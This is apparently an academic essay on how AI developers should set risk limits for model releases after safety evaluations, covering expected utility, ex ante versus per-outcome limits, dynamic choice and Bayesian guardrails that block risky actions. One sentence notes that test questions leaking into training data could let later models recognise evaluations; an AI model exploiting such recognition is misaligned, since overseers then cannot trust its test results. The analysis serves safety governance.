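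A defender of fixed limits can reply that the people who gain from a release are often not those it endangers. Expected utility adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a customer's convenience can offset a stranger's injury. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would accept exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A ceiling on harm doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't determine who bears the risk and who benefits. But it does prevent gains to some people, however large, from justifying unlimited danger to others.

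Expected utility theory also gives no weight to a risk that leads to no harm. In the running example, 472 of the 552 releases after alarms would do no serious harm, and each of those counts as a full gain of 1. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, might say that the developer wronged the people it exposed to risk in those cases too, by acting recklessly. That objection is about how large the risk was when the developer acted, so it fits a limit on risk better than a penalty for harm.

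Another problem with benefits is that the developer, which earns money from the release, will usually estimate them. Under the rule r(x) < b(x) / H, overstating the benefit tenfold has the same effect as understating the risk tenfold. Under a fixed limit, only understating the risk would help the developer. This matters most in close cases. At a risk of 1.13%, a developer need only claim a benefit 13% larger than 1, and nobody could tell whether a claim of that size was honest or hopeful. After an alarm, it would have to claim a benefit of more than 14.5, but people do make such claims about AI, and expected utility theory has no built-in defence against them.

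One possible defence of a risk limit is to cap the value of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. If enough lives are at stake, that theory permits up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. Similarly, if no release could be worth more than 5 and a serious harm counts as a loss of 100, no release is acceptable above a 5% risk. Someone who accepts expected utility theory can therefore adopt a per-outcome ceiling as a backstop to weighing risks against benefits. The drawback is that once the good at stake is close to the cap, any further good counts for almost nothing.

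### The jump at the limit

Limits on risk also seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) asks why going to a football game should be acceptable if there is a 27% chance that it breaks a promise, but strictly prohibited if the chance is 28%. A 1% limit on the risk from a release raises the same question, because it would allow a release at 0.99% and prohibit one at 1.01%.

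Every yes-or-no rule has a cut-off, including expected utility, but the rules differ in how much is at stake there. If a release has a benefit of 1 and risk is weighted at 100, releasing at a risk of 0.9% gains 0.1 and releasing at 1.1% loses 0.1, so a mistake near expected utility's cut-off loses little value. With the same weight, a fixed limit of 1% makes the developer forgo a release with a benefit of 3 and a risk of 1.1%, which would be worth 1.9.

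Tarsney derives the number from stochastic dominance, which compares options without measuring how much better one result is than another. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. You may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would enjoy going to a game more. Only painting can give you the value of a kept promise. If the chance that you promised is 50% or higher, painting is also at least as likely as the game to reach the value of an enjoyable game, so painting dominates. Below 50%, the game is more likely to reach that value, so neither option dominates.

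This derives an exact threshold from a general principle, but the threshold is of little use for releasing AI models. In the running example, the risk after an alarm is 14.5%, far below the 50% threshold. Tarsney concedes that the threshold looks too lax for grave wrongs, since a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing an innocent person just because the probability is only 49%. He presents it as a minimum level of caution that other principles may add to.

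Practice in other industries doesn't settle the number either. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators set the acceptable risk of death for an individual at one in a million per year, seemingly because they copied it from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Some industries use two limits to make the change from acceptable to unacceptable risk less abrupt. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and between the two the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A speed limit is useful even though its last few kilometres per hour are arbitrary, and the same may be true of a risk limit, but that is a poor reason to treat 1% as more than a convention.

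### What a number fixed in advance can do

Koessler and colleagues argued for risk limits in June 2024, when AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They argued that limits would focus companies on harm to society, rather than on stand-ins such as computing power, and would help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. Putting different dangers on one scale would also let a company allocate its safety effort consistently. A regulator that sets a limit can leave companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a list of required measures might soon be out of date.

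None of these arguments favours a limit over a rule to release only when b(x) exceeds H r(x). That rule also counts harm to outsiders, puts dangers on one scale, ties the estimate to a decision and leaves the choice of safeguards open. Koessler and colleagues themselves note that a company can allocate safety effort consistently by estimating risks, without setting a limit.

Their remaining argument does favour a limit. Once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. After an alarm, the developer has already trained and paid for the model and may have announced a launch date. Setting a numerical limit beforehand makes it harder to move the standard. A developer could get part of this protection by fixing H and a method for measuring benefits in advance, but it would still have to estimate the particular model's benefit under the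 same incentives.

The pressure then shifts to the risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues list this among the arguments against limits. They suggest using outside assessors and dividing the estimate among people who each see only part of it. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps with thinking up a weapon, another with acquiring the materials, and others with the later steps. This would make it harder for any of them to aim for a convenient total.

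Their main worry was that AI risk estimates are unreliable, partly because there had been few past incidents and partly because companies knew what their models could do while governments knew more about likely attackers. They added that a general-purpose technology has countless effects, not all of which its maker should answer for, and that choosing an acceptable level of risk means deciding questions such as how much to value a human life. They concluded that risk limits should inform release decisions but not determine them. However, the unreliability of r(x) is an equally strong objection to prices, since both rules use r(x), and a price also requires an estimate of b(x).

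Later work has kept much of this position. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They want developers to sort models into levels of risk and decide in advance how to respond to each level. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They think benefits should count too, but that measuring them needs more work before anyone can weigh them against risks. In 2025, then, a fixed limit was still partly a substitute for weighing risks against benefits.

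### Two releases that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a developer releases two models, each with an independent 0.8% risk of serious harm. Each release meets a 1% limit, but the probability that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so together they exceed it. Weighing risk against benefit avoids this inconsistency. If each release has a benefit of 1 and the risk of harm has a weight of 100, each has a net value of 1 − 100 × 0.008 = 0.2, and the two together have a net value of 0.4.

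Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever good they would do. In their case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory lets you kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who endangers them innocently, and you aren't sure which describes each skier. If the theory tolerates a small enough chance of killing an innocent person, it may permit shooting each skier but prohibit shooting both. A strict risk limit has the same structure as these theories, since no benefit can justify exceeding it.

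Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, states a principle that such theories violate. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply to a bomb technician who can safely cut either the red wire or the blue wire but would set off the bomb by cutting both, because neither cut is right regardless of the other. Two models that become dangerous only in combination would be like the two wires, but neither of the models with 0.8% risks makes the other more dangerous.

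Huemer recommends giving up absolute prohibitions and weighting each consideration by the probability that it applies. A consideration that would have weight W if it certainly applied has weight p × W if it applies with probability p. Expected utility treats harm this way, with H as the weight and r(x) as the probability. Those who want to keep a limit have several replies.

One option is to make the limit cover everything the developer does, so that the second release is permissible only if the first did not happen. Huemer objects with an example from criminal trials. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million convictions just inside this standard, about ten innocent people would be in prison. The courts would almost certainly have punished someone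 innocent, so their total risk would far exceed the 1% limit even though each verdict was extremely careful.

It is also unclear whose acts should count toward the limit. If every jury's verdicts count, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify. If only a jury's own verdicts count, one jury might need 95% certainty of guilt while another might need 99% because its members had already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. Tarsney finds it similarly implausible that one person may take a risk forbidden to another merely because the other has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

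Such budgets seem less strange for companies. Governments already limit fishing catches and pollution, and a fleet that has caught its quota must stop even if the next fish is no different from the last. But if each company had its own budget, a company that split in two would have two budgets, and each new developer would add to the total risk.

Tarsney prefers to judge every choice separately. On his view, shooting both skiers is two permissible choices, even if a marksman carries them out with one bullet. He admits the awkward consequence that if the only options are to shoot both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and it is impermissible because its risk is above the threshold. If AI releases were judged this way, a developer whose release carries a 1.6% risk could divide it into two releases of about 0.8% each, perhaps by region, and pass a 1% limit twice. Risk would also accumulate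 across releases that each met the limit. If a developer made 100 independent releases at 1% each, the chance of at least one serious harm would be 63%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) suggest in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty: a reply to Jackson and Smith* that the threshold view avoids the problem if the prohibition is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier could then object only to the risk that he himself is innocent and gets shot, and that risk is below the threshold in both cases.

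In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier may not impose more than a 10% risk on any innocent person. He could end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Shooting the man breaks the limit, but destroying a city doesn't, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. The same flaw could also allow the release of an AI model that endangers the whole world. The individual limit of one in a million per year, applied to eight billion people, would tolerate 8,000 expected deaths a year. Many regulators therefore set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

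The individual approach also fails when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer concedes that this problem may seem less serious because such cases are rarer. But they would be normal with widely used AI models, because each model exposes much the same public to risk.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the difficulty is general. He considers rules that forbid an act when its riskiness, measured in any of several ways, passes a fixed threshold. No such rule can meet four conditions together:

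- it gives a verdict on every act
- it permits some acts that might violate a moral constraint
- it forbids some acts that are not certain to violate one
- it gives morally equivalent acts the same verdict

Permitted risks add up, so a series of permitted acts can carry the same overall risk as a single forbidden act. The fourth condition then requires the same verdict on both. Lee-Stronach argues that other kinds of absolute prohibition, without a fixed threshold, can meet the conditions.

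Anyone who can justify treating one level of description as special, such as the single act rather than the series, can avoid the conclusion of his proof. That is hard to justify in a moral theory, but a regulator can simply stipulate the level, as aviation regulators do when they set a limit per flight-hour. This stipulation is a policy choice, and it can matter more than the numerical limit.

### What the limit sums over

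The table shows how much depends on this choice, assuming that the risks are independent and that every developer builds five models a year, tests each as in the running example with a 2% prior, and releases a model only after quiet results.

| What the limit covers | Probability of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|
| One release, after a quiet result | 0.21% |
| One model, over both possible test results | 0.20% |
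| One developer's models in a year | 1.0% |
| Five developers' models in a year | 4.9% |
| Five developers' models in ten years | 39% |

The developers behave identically in every row, but a "1% limit" would be easy to meet in the first two, just attainable in the third and impossible to meet in the last two. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

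A limit also adds together the risks from different kinds of harm. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the overall level about the same. For AI, they suggest twelve months as a possible period for measuring risk, to match the business cycle, but warn that developing a biological weapon may take longer, so some harm would fall outside the period. They also leave open how a limit should treat competitors' models.

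Anterola and colleagues propose common limits on the expected extra harm per year, added up over the different ways of misusing a model. For cyberattacks, they compare this yearly sum with a Californian law that counts the damage from a single incident, but warn that the two quantities don't match. Like Koessler and colleagues, they don't intend their calculation to determine whether a developer may release a model.

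Risk accumulates across models, years and developers because each can add more harm. But only one evaluation outcome happens, so total risk across outcomes can never be higher than the highest conditional risk. The problem of the two releases is therefore a reason to set limits that cover several models or several developers, but not a reason to average over the results that a single test might have given.

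If release after a quiet result and release after an alarm each meet a per-outcome limit, then a plan to release after either result also meets it. An ex ante limit doesn't have this property. Suppose the prior is 2.2%. Releasing only after a quiet result then carries a total risk of 0.22%, and releasing only after an alarm carries 0.88%, so either plan meets a 1% limit. Releasing after either result carries 1.1% and exceeds it. Under an ex ante limit, whether the developer may release after an alarm therefore depends on what it would have done after a quiet result, even though that result can no longer occur.

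## Deciding after an alarming result

Suppose the developer in the running example has adopted the plan to release its model whatever the test finds. With a 2% prior, the plan's total risk is 1.0%, which just meets a 1% ex ante limit. The test then raises an alarm, and the risk conditional on that result is 14.5%. The ex ante limit still permits release, and the developer has to decide whether to proceed.

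The best argument for going ahead is that the developer allowed for this result when it chose the plan. It knew that an alarm had a 5.52% chance and that the risk after one would be 14.5%, and it included both figures in its calculation of the 1.0% total risk. If that total was acceptable before the test, an alarm that matches those figures is no reason to reject it. Dropping the plan would also give up the benefit the developer chose it for, even though most releases after an alarm would do no serious harm.

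This argument works better for a regulator that oversees many models than for a single developer that has already seen an alarm, because many of the regulator's models do get quiet results. Releases after quiet results are safe enough to keep the overall rate of serious harm at 1%. But the regulator can allow those releases without also allowing releases after alarms, which make up only 5.5% of all releases but account for 80% of the serious harm.

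The case against release is that once an alarm has occurred, its low prior probability does not reduce the danger to the public. Before the test, that low probability was a good reason to expect the model to be safe, but releasing the model now would expose the public to a 14.5% chance of serious harm. Suppose the developer sells the model, with all its test results, to another company that has the same 1% ex ante limit. The buyer had no plan before the test, so it cannot average the risk over a quiet result. Its total risk from releasing the model would be 14.5%, which the limit forbids. The same limit would have let the seller release the same model on the same evidence, and it is hard to see why the people exposed should care which company owns it.

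People often defend fixed plans as a protection against temptation, and Koessler and colleagues defended risk limits partly on this ground. After an alarming result, a developer that has paid to train a model is tempted to release it. A binding plan helps if it requires the developer to withhold the model, but a binding plan to release it only stops the developer from becoming more careful.

### What happens when the developer recalculates

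Before the test in the running example, the ex ante limit requires that

0.0552 × 0.145 × d(alarm) + 0.9448 × 0.0021 × d(quiet) ≤ 0.01.

Once the alarm has happened, its probability is 1 and the probability of a quiet result is 0. If the developer applies the limit afresh with these probabilities, it gets

1 × 0.145 × d(alarm) + 0 × 0.0021 × d(quiet) ≤ 0.01.

After an alarming result, the quiet result no longer contributes to the total risk, so the limit becomes 0.145 × d(alarm) ≤ 0.01. A definite release has d(alarm) = 1, so the limit now forbids it. The same reasoning gives r(x) d(x) ≤ e for any outcome x and any ex ante limit e.

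The developer could still meet that condition by holding a lottery that leads to release with a probability of 0.01 / 0.145, or 6.9%. But the lottery's result is itself an outcome. If the result is release and the developer recalculates, d(x) is 1 and the condition becomes r(x) ≤ e. An ex ante limit that the developer recalculates immediately before every release is therefore a per-outcome limit at the same number.

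So the ex ante limit remains a different rule only if the developer stays bound by its original calculation. After an alarm, the developer must still multiply 14.5% by 0.0552, the pre-test probability of an alarm, even though the alarm has now happened. It can bind itself by writing down, before the test, the highest risk it will accept after each result. For an alarm, that figure is the 14.5% that remains after allowing for releases that follow quiet results. Fixing in advance how heavily harm counts against benefit would have much the same effect. But once an alarm has occurred, the only justification for the 14.5% figure is the releases that would have followed quiet results, which can no longer happen.

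If more tests remain, a new risk calculation averages over their possible results, so it matters when the developer recalculates. Moshe Haviv's counterexample in constrained optimisation concerns multi-stage problems of this kind.

### Looking only at what can still happen

Recalculating after each result follows from decision-tree consequentialism, the principle that you should treat the point you have reached in a decision tree as the start of a new tree. A decision tree is a diagram that branches at each choice or chance event.

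Lotito's review of this literature, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains how the economist Peter Hammond used such a principle to defend expected utility in 1988. Hammond assumed that only the consequences of an act matter, and added dynamic consistency, the requirement that you carry out the plan you adopted unless you learn something the plan did not allow for. From these he derived the independence axiom. If you prefer A to B, this axiom requires you to prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, provided the other 90% leads to the same result either way.

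Many people's preferences break this axiom. In an example that Lotito takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, someone prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options now carry an added 66% chance of getting nothing.

Now suppose the two steps happen in order. The person has a 66% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between the certain $2,400 and the gamble. At the outset they plan to gamble, because that gives them a 33% chance of $2,500. If they reach the choice, they want the certain $2,400 instead. This change of mind can lose them money. Suppose they were also offered, at the outset, a 34% chance of $2,401 and $1 otherwise. They would turn it down because they plan to gamble, and then end up with a 34% chance of $2,400 and nothing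 otherwise, which is a dollar worse in either case.

A developer with an ex ante limit can end up in the same position. Suppose it must choose, before testing, between the full model, with a benefit of 1, and a cut-down version with a benefit of 0.97. The cut-down version has a 0.5% risk that no test would change. What the developer should do depends on how it treats its own future decisions.

A myopic developer picks the plan that looks best at each moment, without asking whether it will follow through. It builds the full model, intending to release it whatever the result, but after an alarm it recalculates and withholds the model. A sophisticated developer foresees that it would withhold the model, so it rejects that plan as unrealistic and builds the cut-down version. McClennen proposed a third approach, called resolute choice. A resolute developer adopts the plan that looks best at the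 start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently starting afresh.

| Developer | What it does | Expected benefit | Total risk | Expected utility if a serious harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Builds the full model, withholds it after an alarm | 0.945 | 0.20% | 0.74 |
| Sophisticated | Builds and releases the cut-down model | 0.97 | 0.50% | 0.47 |
| Resolute | Builds the full model, releases it after any result | 1.00 | 1.0% | 0 |

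McClennen defends resolute choice on the practical ground that a person who can stick to a plan does better, by their own standards, than one who has to plan around a later change of mind. The table supports this if only benefit counts below the limit. If a serious harm also counts as a loss of 100, the order reverses, and the myopic developer's change of mind gives the best result of the three. The public also bears most of the extra risk when a developer is resolute, whereas the person who sticks to the gamble in the money example bears it alone.

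Resolute choice also conflicts with decision-tree consequentialism, because a resolute developer releases a model that it would withhold if it had just acquired that model. Bradley and Stefánsson report in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists think rationality requires the sophisticated approach.

The economist Mark Machina defends keeping to the plan in a different way. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he rejects the assumption that branches which did not occur are irrelevant. In a phrase that Lotito quotes, he describes a risk that someone has already run as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". A past risk can still affect later choices, just as what you ate at lunch affects how much dinner you want. On this view, a developer that has just seen an alarming result should still compare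 whole plans, including the chance they gave of a result that raised no alarm.

Sometimes a branch that did not occur clearly matters. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which somebody must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. Many people would rather toss a coin than pick one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. If Bobbie wins, Robbie might point out that tossing a coin is fairer than giving Bobbie the good, and ask for another toss. The natural answer is that Robbie has had his chance. This answer relies on something that could have happened but didn't, and it seems reasonable.

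The same answer is harder to give to someone whom a release endangers. The coin toss was valuable in itself because it treated Robbie and Bobbie equally, whereas the chance of a reassuring test result was valuable only because the model might turn out to be safe. The alarming result has made safety much less likely. Machina's argument shows that keeping to a plan need not be irrational, but a developer that relies on it still has to explain why the lost chance of a reassuring result should count in favour of this release.

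Hammond has not accepted Machina's reply. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he derives the independence axiom again, this time from the idea that rational people avoid consequences they could have predicted they would regret, and concludes that preferences of Machina's kind are irrational. By regret he means recognising a mistake that was apparent beforehand, rather than bad luck. Harm from a model released after a quiet result may be bad luck, but releasing one at a known risk of 14.5% looks more like a mistake the developer could have foreseen.

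Hammond borrows an illustration from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. A release after an alarm can seem similarly minor because it adds 0.8 percentage points to the plan's total risk, but anyone who approved it separately would be accepting a 14.5% chance of serious harm.

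None of this justifies the per-outcome limit, because Hammond's argument supports expected utility, which sets no limit on risk. A developer with a per-outcome limit ignores evaluation outcomes that did not occur, but it can still make plans that it will later want to drop. In the earlier example of the software flaw, the developer prefers model A before it learns how widespread the flaw is, but prefers model B afterward, whatever it learns. If Hammond is right, both limits are irrational. The per-outcome limit only avoids the fault of counting safe releases that can no longer happen.

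### Cox's two measuring instruments

Statisticians have a similar dispute about results that could have occurred but didn't. In 1958 David Cox imagined a scientist who tosses a coin to choose between a precise measuring instrument and a crude one, and who knows which one the coin selected. The question is whether the error rate the scientist reports should take account of the instrument that wasn't used.

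Suppose the scientist wants to know whether some quantity is zero or positive, and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a positive quantity when it is really zero. The scientist could allow a 5% chance of this error with each instrument, but can detect more real effects if the 5% is an average over the coin toss. The precise instrument detects real effects so easily that the scientist can require a result of, say, five standard errors above zero and still miss very few. That almost eliminates its false alarms. The scientist can then allow a 10% error rate with the crude instrument, by accepting any result more than 1.28 standard errors above zero, and the average is still 5%.

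The best plan under an ex ante limit divides up its allowance of risk in the same way.

But a scientist who used the crude instrument and reported a 5% error rate would mislead readers, because the method gives a false alarm 10% of the time with that instrument. Cox accepted that the average might suit someone who cares only about a rule's long-run performance, though he doubted this was a sensible aim here. He thought only the instrument actually used should count when interpreting the data in hand.

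Cox's argument is stronger for an alarm. The coin toss determines only how precise the scientist's measurement will be and gives no evidence about the quantity being measured. An alarm is evidence about the model itself, so averaging risk over both test results discards the information that the developer ran the test to get.

Cox's argument alone doesn't justify a per-outcome limit, however. Even after the scientist knows which instrument the coin selected, the 10% is an average over all the readings that instrument might give. To get the probability that a particular announcement is false, the scientist also needs a prior, which many statisticians are reluctant to supply. A statistician could agree with Cox about the instruments and still refuse to calculate the 14.5%, because it depends on assuming that 2% of such models are dangerous.

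### Justifying the risk to the people exposed

Moral philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand. The debate is liveliest among contractualists, who hold that an act is permissible only if the agent could justify it to each person it affects. On this view, an agent can't justify killing one person just by adding up small benefits to many others. Risk is then a problem because almost every useful activity, from driving to vaccination, will eventually kill somebody.

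Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should judge a choice by each person's prospects at the time it is made. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a paralysed limb. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick thinks the doctors can justify it to every child because it gives each of them better prospects.

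Sophia Reibetanz had defended the opposing view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argues that if we know a policy will kill somebody, that person has a complaint based on the full harm, even though nobody can yet tell who it will be. On her view, the doctors would have to compare a child's death with a paralysed limb, and would choose the first vaccine.

An ex ante limit differs from Frick's view, though the two may look similar. Frick saw that good prospects at the start can't justify everything that follows. A lottery could pick a few children for fatal medical experiments that would save all the rest, and before the draw every child would have better prospects with the lottery than without it. But once the lottery has picked a child, nobody could justify the experiment to that child. Frick therefore requires that when a procedure has separate steps, each step must be justifiable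 to everyone at the time someone takes it.

A staged release also has separate steps. The developer decides whether to release the model after the test, so it must justify the prospects that people have after the alarm. Suppose that a serious harm would strike one person in 1,000 at random. On Frick's view, the developer must justify to each person a risk of 14.5% × 0.1%, or about one in 6,900. Reibetanz's side would start from the full harm to a victim and discount it, if at all, only by the 14.5% chance that there will be victims. The two views may well disagree about whether to release, but both use the 14.5% rather than the 1.0% that applied before the test.

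The public has not agreed to a plan that includes releases after alarms, so the developer cannot defend such a release by appealing to consent. People who had knowingly agreed to such a plan would have less to complain about afterwards. But even in medical trials, where volunteers agree beforehand, researchers generally have to tell them about significant new findings, and volunteers may withdraw at any time.

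### When the alarm was supposed to be rare

So far we have assumed that the developer knows all the probabilities. In practice, the developer has to estimate them, and the ex ante limit depends on p(x) for rare outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate. To be 95% confident that an outcome has a probability below 1%, a developer would need to test about 300 comparable models without seeing that outcome.

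An error in estimating how likely the alarm was can do a lot of damage, because the limit allows more risk after a rarer outcome. This gives a developer that wants to release a reason to describe the alarm as very unlikely. The developer can learn more about r(x) by studying the model that set off the alarm, but that work cannot establish how likely the alarm was beforehand.

The alarm itself is some evidence, though. If a developer thought that alarms were rare and then sees one, it should put more weight on views that made alarms likely. Suppose that the developer is 95% confident in its original view, on which 2% of such models are dangerous. It gives the other 5% to a rival view on which 30% are dangerous. Both views agree about how well the test works. On the rival view, the probability of an alarm is

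0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.268, or 26.8%.

That is nearly five times the probability on the original view. By Bayes' rule, the rival view's weight after an alarm is

(0.05 × 0.268) / (0.05 × 0.268 + 0.95 × 0.0552) ≈ 0.20.

| | Original view | Rival view | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that are dangerous | 2% | 30% | 3.4% |
| Weight before the test | 95% | 5% | |
| Probability of an alarm | 5.5% | 26.8% | 6.6% |
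| Weight after an alarm | 80% | 20% | |
| Conditional risk after an alarm | 14.5% | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Total risk of releasing regardless | 1.0% | 15% | 1.7% |

One alarm raises the weight of the rival view from 5% to 20% and the conditional risk from 14.5% to 20.7%. If the developer's next model also sets off the alarm, the weight rises to 55% and the risk of releasing that model is 31%.

The 1% per-outcome limit still forbids release after an alarm, whether the risk is 14.5% or 20.7%, and still permits release after a quiet result, which now leaves a risk of 0.36%. The answer under the ex ante limit changes, because the plan to release regardless of the result had a total risk of 1.7% all along and so never met the limit. At most, the limit would have allowed release after every quiet result and after about 49% of alarms.

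This weakens the argument that the developer has learned nothing beyond what it had already allowed for. If the developer left the rival view out of its calculation, the alarm draws attention to a mistake in the plan. Lotito explains that dynamic consistency requires people to keep to their plans only if they have received no new information and made no involuntary error. A developer that discovers such an error can therefore drop the plan without being inconsistent, even on McClennen's or Machina's view.

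A surprising alarm doesn't always suggest greater danger. Suppose the 5% goes instead to the view that the test is oversensitive and raises a false alarm for 30% of safe models, while only 2% of models are dangerous. Under this rival view, the probability of an alarm is 31%, so an alarm raises the view's weight from 5% to 23%. The risk after the alarm falls from 14.5% to 11.8%. Developers will naturally find this explanation attractive, and sometimes it will be true. They can check it by running the test on older models that the public has used for years without serious harm. If many of those also set off the alarm, the test is probably oversensitive.

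### The worst view that remains plausible

If the rival view is right, the risk is 44.8%, but weighting the two views still gives 20.7%. A more cautious developer could act on the highest risk given by any view that the evidence has not yet made implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how to do this for a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is above a threshold.

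They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, the result will be too low whenever the member who is right gives an above-average estimate, whereas the highest estimate can never be too low.

Some theories are more plausible than others, and a far-fetched one can make almost anything look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by their probability given the data and keep a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory gives. They prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is at least as high as the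 true risk at every point in time.

They apply the bound to single actions, but the same reasoning works for a release. In the example where the rival view is that 30% of models are dangerous, with α set at 0.1, the rival view has a weight of 20% after an alarm, so it stays and the developer treats the risk as 44.8%. After a quiet result, its weight is only 3.9%, so it drops out. The developer then treats the risk as 0.21% and can release under a 1% per-outcome limit.

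That seems like a sensible way to be cautious, but with α at 0.1 the proof gives no guarantee if the rival view is true. The rival view's prior probability is 5%, so a 90% guarantee needs α below 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. At that setting, a quiet result doesn't rule out the rival view either. The developer then has to treat the risk after a quiet result as 4.1%, so it can't release the model under the 1% limit whatever the test finds. With α at 0.0045, ruling out the rival view would take ten quiet results in a row, from ten different models, and most developers could not wait that long.

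Bengio and colleagues found the same difficulty in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten arms of a gambling machine without knowing how well each arm paid, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list preventing excessive caution as an open problem.

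Relying on the worst plausible view can also make a developer change its mind in the opposite direction. If α is 0.045, the rival view counts before the test because its weight is 5%. On that view, a plan to release only after a quiet result has a total risk of 3.0%, so a 1% ex ante limit forbids it. After a quiet result, the rival view's weight falls to 3.9%, below α, and it no longer counts. The risk is now 0.21%, so a fresh calculation permits the release.

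The guarantee also requires the list to include the true theory from the start, with some prior probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept a related limit on their safety claim for a newer design, which withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much. They claim it is safe only relative to what the system should believe given its data, and exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Similarly, if 30% of such models are dangerous but nobody at the developer has considered that possibility, picking the worst of the views they did consider won't protect anyone from that danger.

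## Deciding whether to test, and with what test

So far the developer has always run the test and decided only how to respond to the result. But it must also decide whether to test and which test to use. If the test is free, a developer that weighs harm against benefit has no reason to skip it. A developer that works under a risk limit may prefer not to know the result, or to use a test that misses some dangerous models.

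### Good's theorem

The value of information is how much better you expect to do if you learn a test result before deciding. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has a negative value for someone who maximises expected utility. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds earlier versions in Leonard Savage's work and in two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

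Let j stand for an option, here release or withhold, and k for a test result. Write g(k, j) for the probability of result k times the expected utility of option j after that result. Without the test, the developer has to pick one option for every case, so the best it can expect is

max over j of [Σ over k of g(k, j)].

With the test, it can pick the best option for each result, and expects

Σ over k of [max over j of g(k, j)].

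The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the developer can still pick, after any result, the option it would have picked without the test. The second is larger if some result would lead the developer to a better option.

In the running example, with a 2% prior and a serious harm counted as 100 times the benefit of a release, always releasing and never releasing are both worth 0. With the test, the developer can release only after a quiet result, which makes the test worth 0.74. A perfect test, one that caught every dangerous model and never raised a false alarm, would be worth 0.98.

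Skyrms points out that the proof assumes running the test does not change the thing it measures. Costello breaks this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. An AI test would have a milder version of this problem if its questions leaked into training data and later models learned to recognise them.

The developer must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. A company that expects its managers to explain away every alarming result might be in that position, although it would do better to have someone else interpret the results.

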